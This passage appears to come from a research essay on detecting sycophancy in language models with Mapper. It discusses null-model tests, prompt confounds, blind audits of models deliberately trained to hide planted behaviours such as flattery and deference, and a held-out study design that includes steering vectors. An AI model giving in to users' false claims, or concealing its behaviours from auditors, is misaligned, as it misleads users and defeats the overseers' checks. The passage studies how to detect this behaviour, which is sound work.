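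Topaz (2026), in *A Null Model for Assessing Mapper-Based Subtype Claims*, proposes a better comparison. The analyst generates random Gaussian clouds with the same variances and correlations as the data, runs the whole Mapper procedure on each, and checks whether the groups in the real data differ more strongly than those in the clouds. The null hypothesis is that the data come from one Gaussian population, so a significant result means that an elongated or tilted Gaussian cloud is not enough to explain the groups.

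Topaz applied this test to approximate replications of four published analyses. One was a Mapper study of Dutch breast cancer data that came after the 2011 paper, and its groups were not significant (*p* = 0.24 with one filter and 0.10 with two). None of the four analyses was significant after Topaz excluded groups with a single member, although all four had been highly significant under permutation. Topaz also surveyed ten published Mapper studies and found that only one had compared the graph with a null model.

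However, the test can miss real groups. In US congressional votes, Mapper's groups corresponded closely to the two parties, yet *p* was 0.95. The two-mode example shows why. The modes are centred at −5 and +5 along one direction, which gives the pooled data a standard deviation of about 5.1. A Gaussian cloud with that spread runs smoothly from about −17 to +17, so its end slices differ more than the two modes do. In simulations, the test almost never detected two populations whose averages differed in every coordinate.

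The test also gives false positives when a distribution has heavy tails, meaning more extreme values than a Gaussian. In a simulation with only one population, it rejected 79.5% of such clouds. This is a serious concern because activations often have a few very large coordinates. To test for separate groups in general, Topaz recommends other methods, such as the dip test, which checks whether a one-dimensional distribution has more than one peak.

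### Confounds and matched prompts

Even a significant group may reflect the prompt rather than a behavioural mode. Four confounds are particularly likely in language models, and each requires a different kind of matching.

| Confound | How it can imitate a sycophantic mode | Matched comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Most flattering answers concern users' poems | Same question in both conditions |
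| Prompt template | One condition always begins with "You are a friendly assistant" | Every template equally often in both conditions |
| Length | Prompts with a user's opinion are longer | Neutral text of the same length in the other prompts |
| Trigger text | Activations reflect the user's opinion even if the model ignores it | Prompts with similar opinions, where the model gives in to some and resists others |

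The last comparison introduces another confound, because a model may give in to the user more often when it is unsure of the answer. The researcher can ask each question without the user's opinion, measure the model's confidence, and then compare questions with similar confidence.

### Blind tests on models with planted behaviours

A researcher can test a discovery method on models with a hidden behaviour that the researcher knows but the analyst using the method does not. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for such tests in *AuditBench*. Each version has one of 14 behaviours, including flattery and deference to users, and was also trained not to confess it. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it.

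The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could talk to the target and use one extra tool. It guessed the behaviour ten times, and a separate model judged whether any guess was right. With conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generated many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58%.

Tools that used activations helped less. For one set of document-trained models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made almost no difference for models trained on conversations. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model. None of the 13 set-ups used persistent homology or Mapper. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the investigator reach the right answer. A test of Mapper should therefore measure how often investigators reach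 the correct diagnosis, rather than how informative the graph looks.

An auditor with ten guesses can be right by luck, so the test also needs models with no planted behaviour. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) lets its blind auditor answer that a model has no hidden behaviour, but also instructs it to commit to the most likely behaviour even on weak evidence, which may encourage false alarms.

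The planted behaviour must also be present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set two criteria before checking 13 AuditBench models. Each model had to show its behaviour on more than 50% of the prompts meant to trigger it. That rate also had to exceed the rate for the original model, Qwen3-14B, by more than 20 percentage points, even at the low end of the 95% confidence interval. Only seven models passed, so failure to find a behaviour in one of the other six would be weak evidence against the method.

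In a test of topology, all the activations in a cloud should come from the same model, because comparing a planted model with the original might only show that training had shifted the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 models with six of the behaviours for developing tools. An analyst could tune Mapper on deference to users, which is one of the six, and then test it on flattery, which is not. If the method flagged eight of ten planted models and one of ten clean ones, chance would produce a difference that large in the right direction about 0.3% of the time.

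### A study design for sycophancy

After a method passes such a test, a researcher could use it to look for sycophancy that nobody planted. The study could start with 2,000 factual questions that the model answers correctly when the user gives no opinion. Each question needs two prompts, one where the user confidently gives the right answer and one where the user gives a wrong answer with equal confidence. The right and wrong answers should have the same number of tokens, and both sets of prompts should use the same mix of templates.

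The researcher records the activation at the prompt's last token and then the model's most likely answer, because random sampling could produce both sycophantic and accurate answers from the same activation. Suppose the model gives the sycophantic answer on 30% of the questions.

Both versions contain a confident opinion, so its presence cannot separate them. If a group contains all the wrong-answer prompts, including those where the model does not give in, that would suggest the model recognises a false claim. A sycophantic mode should consist mainly of the prompts where the model gives in.

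The researcher assigns 1,000 questions to exploration and holds back the other 1,000, keeping both versions of each question together. An analyst who does not know the model's answers explores the first half. Before anyone looks at the second half, the analyst fixes the layer, the number of PCA components, the distance, the filter, the cover and the clustering rule. The analyst also names up to five candidate groups and sets a rule for assigning new activations to them, such as using the group of the nearest exploratory activation.

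In the sealed half, the model gives in on 300 of the 1,000 wrong-answer prompts. Suppose one candidate group contains 80 of the 1,000 prompts, and the model gives in on 48 of those 80. The expected number is 24, with a standard deviation of about 4, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with five groups to test. A permutation test is valid here because the analyst formed the groups without using the model's answers. Shuffling the answers only among questions with similar topics and confidence would show whether topic or confidence explains the excess. Even if neither does, the group accounts for only 16% of the sycophantic answers.

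This result would link the group to sycophancy but would not show that a gap surrounds it. To test for a gap, the researcher could apply the dip test to the sealed activations along a direction fixed in advance, and compare the Mapper graph with graphs of covariance-matched point clouds.

K-means should be run on the same activations, with the same PCA components and the same limit of five groups. If it finds an equally sycophantic group, Mapper was unnecessary. Clustering the text of the prompts is also useful, because a group that appears there too may reflect only wording. A linear probe trained on the exploratory half uses labels, which Mapper does not, so it is more of a benchmark than a competitor. If the probe predicts sycophancy well and Mapper finds nothing, the mode probably shifts activations without leaving a gap between the sycophantic ones and the rest.

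Finally, the researcher tests whether the group's position in activation space affects the answers. They use the exploratory half to compute a steering vector, which is the group's average activation minus the average for similar questions on which the model did not give in. Subtracting this vector on the sealed prompts should make the model give in to wrong answers less often, and the reduction should be larger than with random vectors of the same length. Agreement with right answers should barely change. If it also falls, the vector affects agreement in general, as Buchan's partly did. If neither changes, the group may still help predict sycophancy, but the experiment gives no evidence that this direction causes it.
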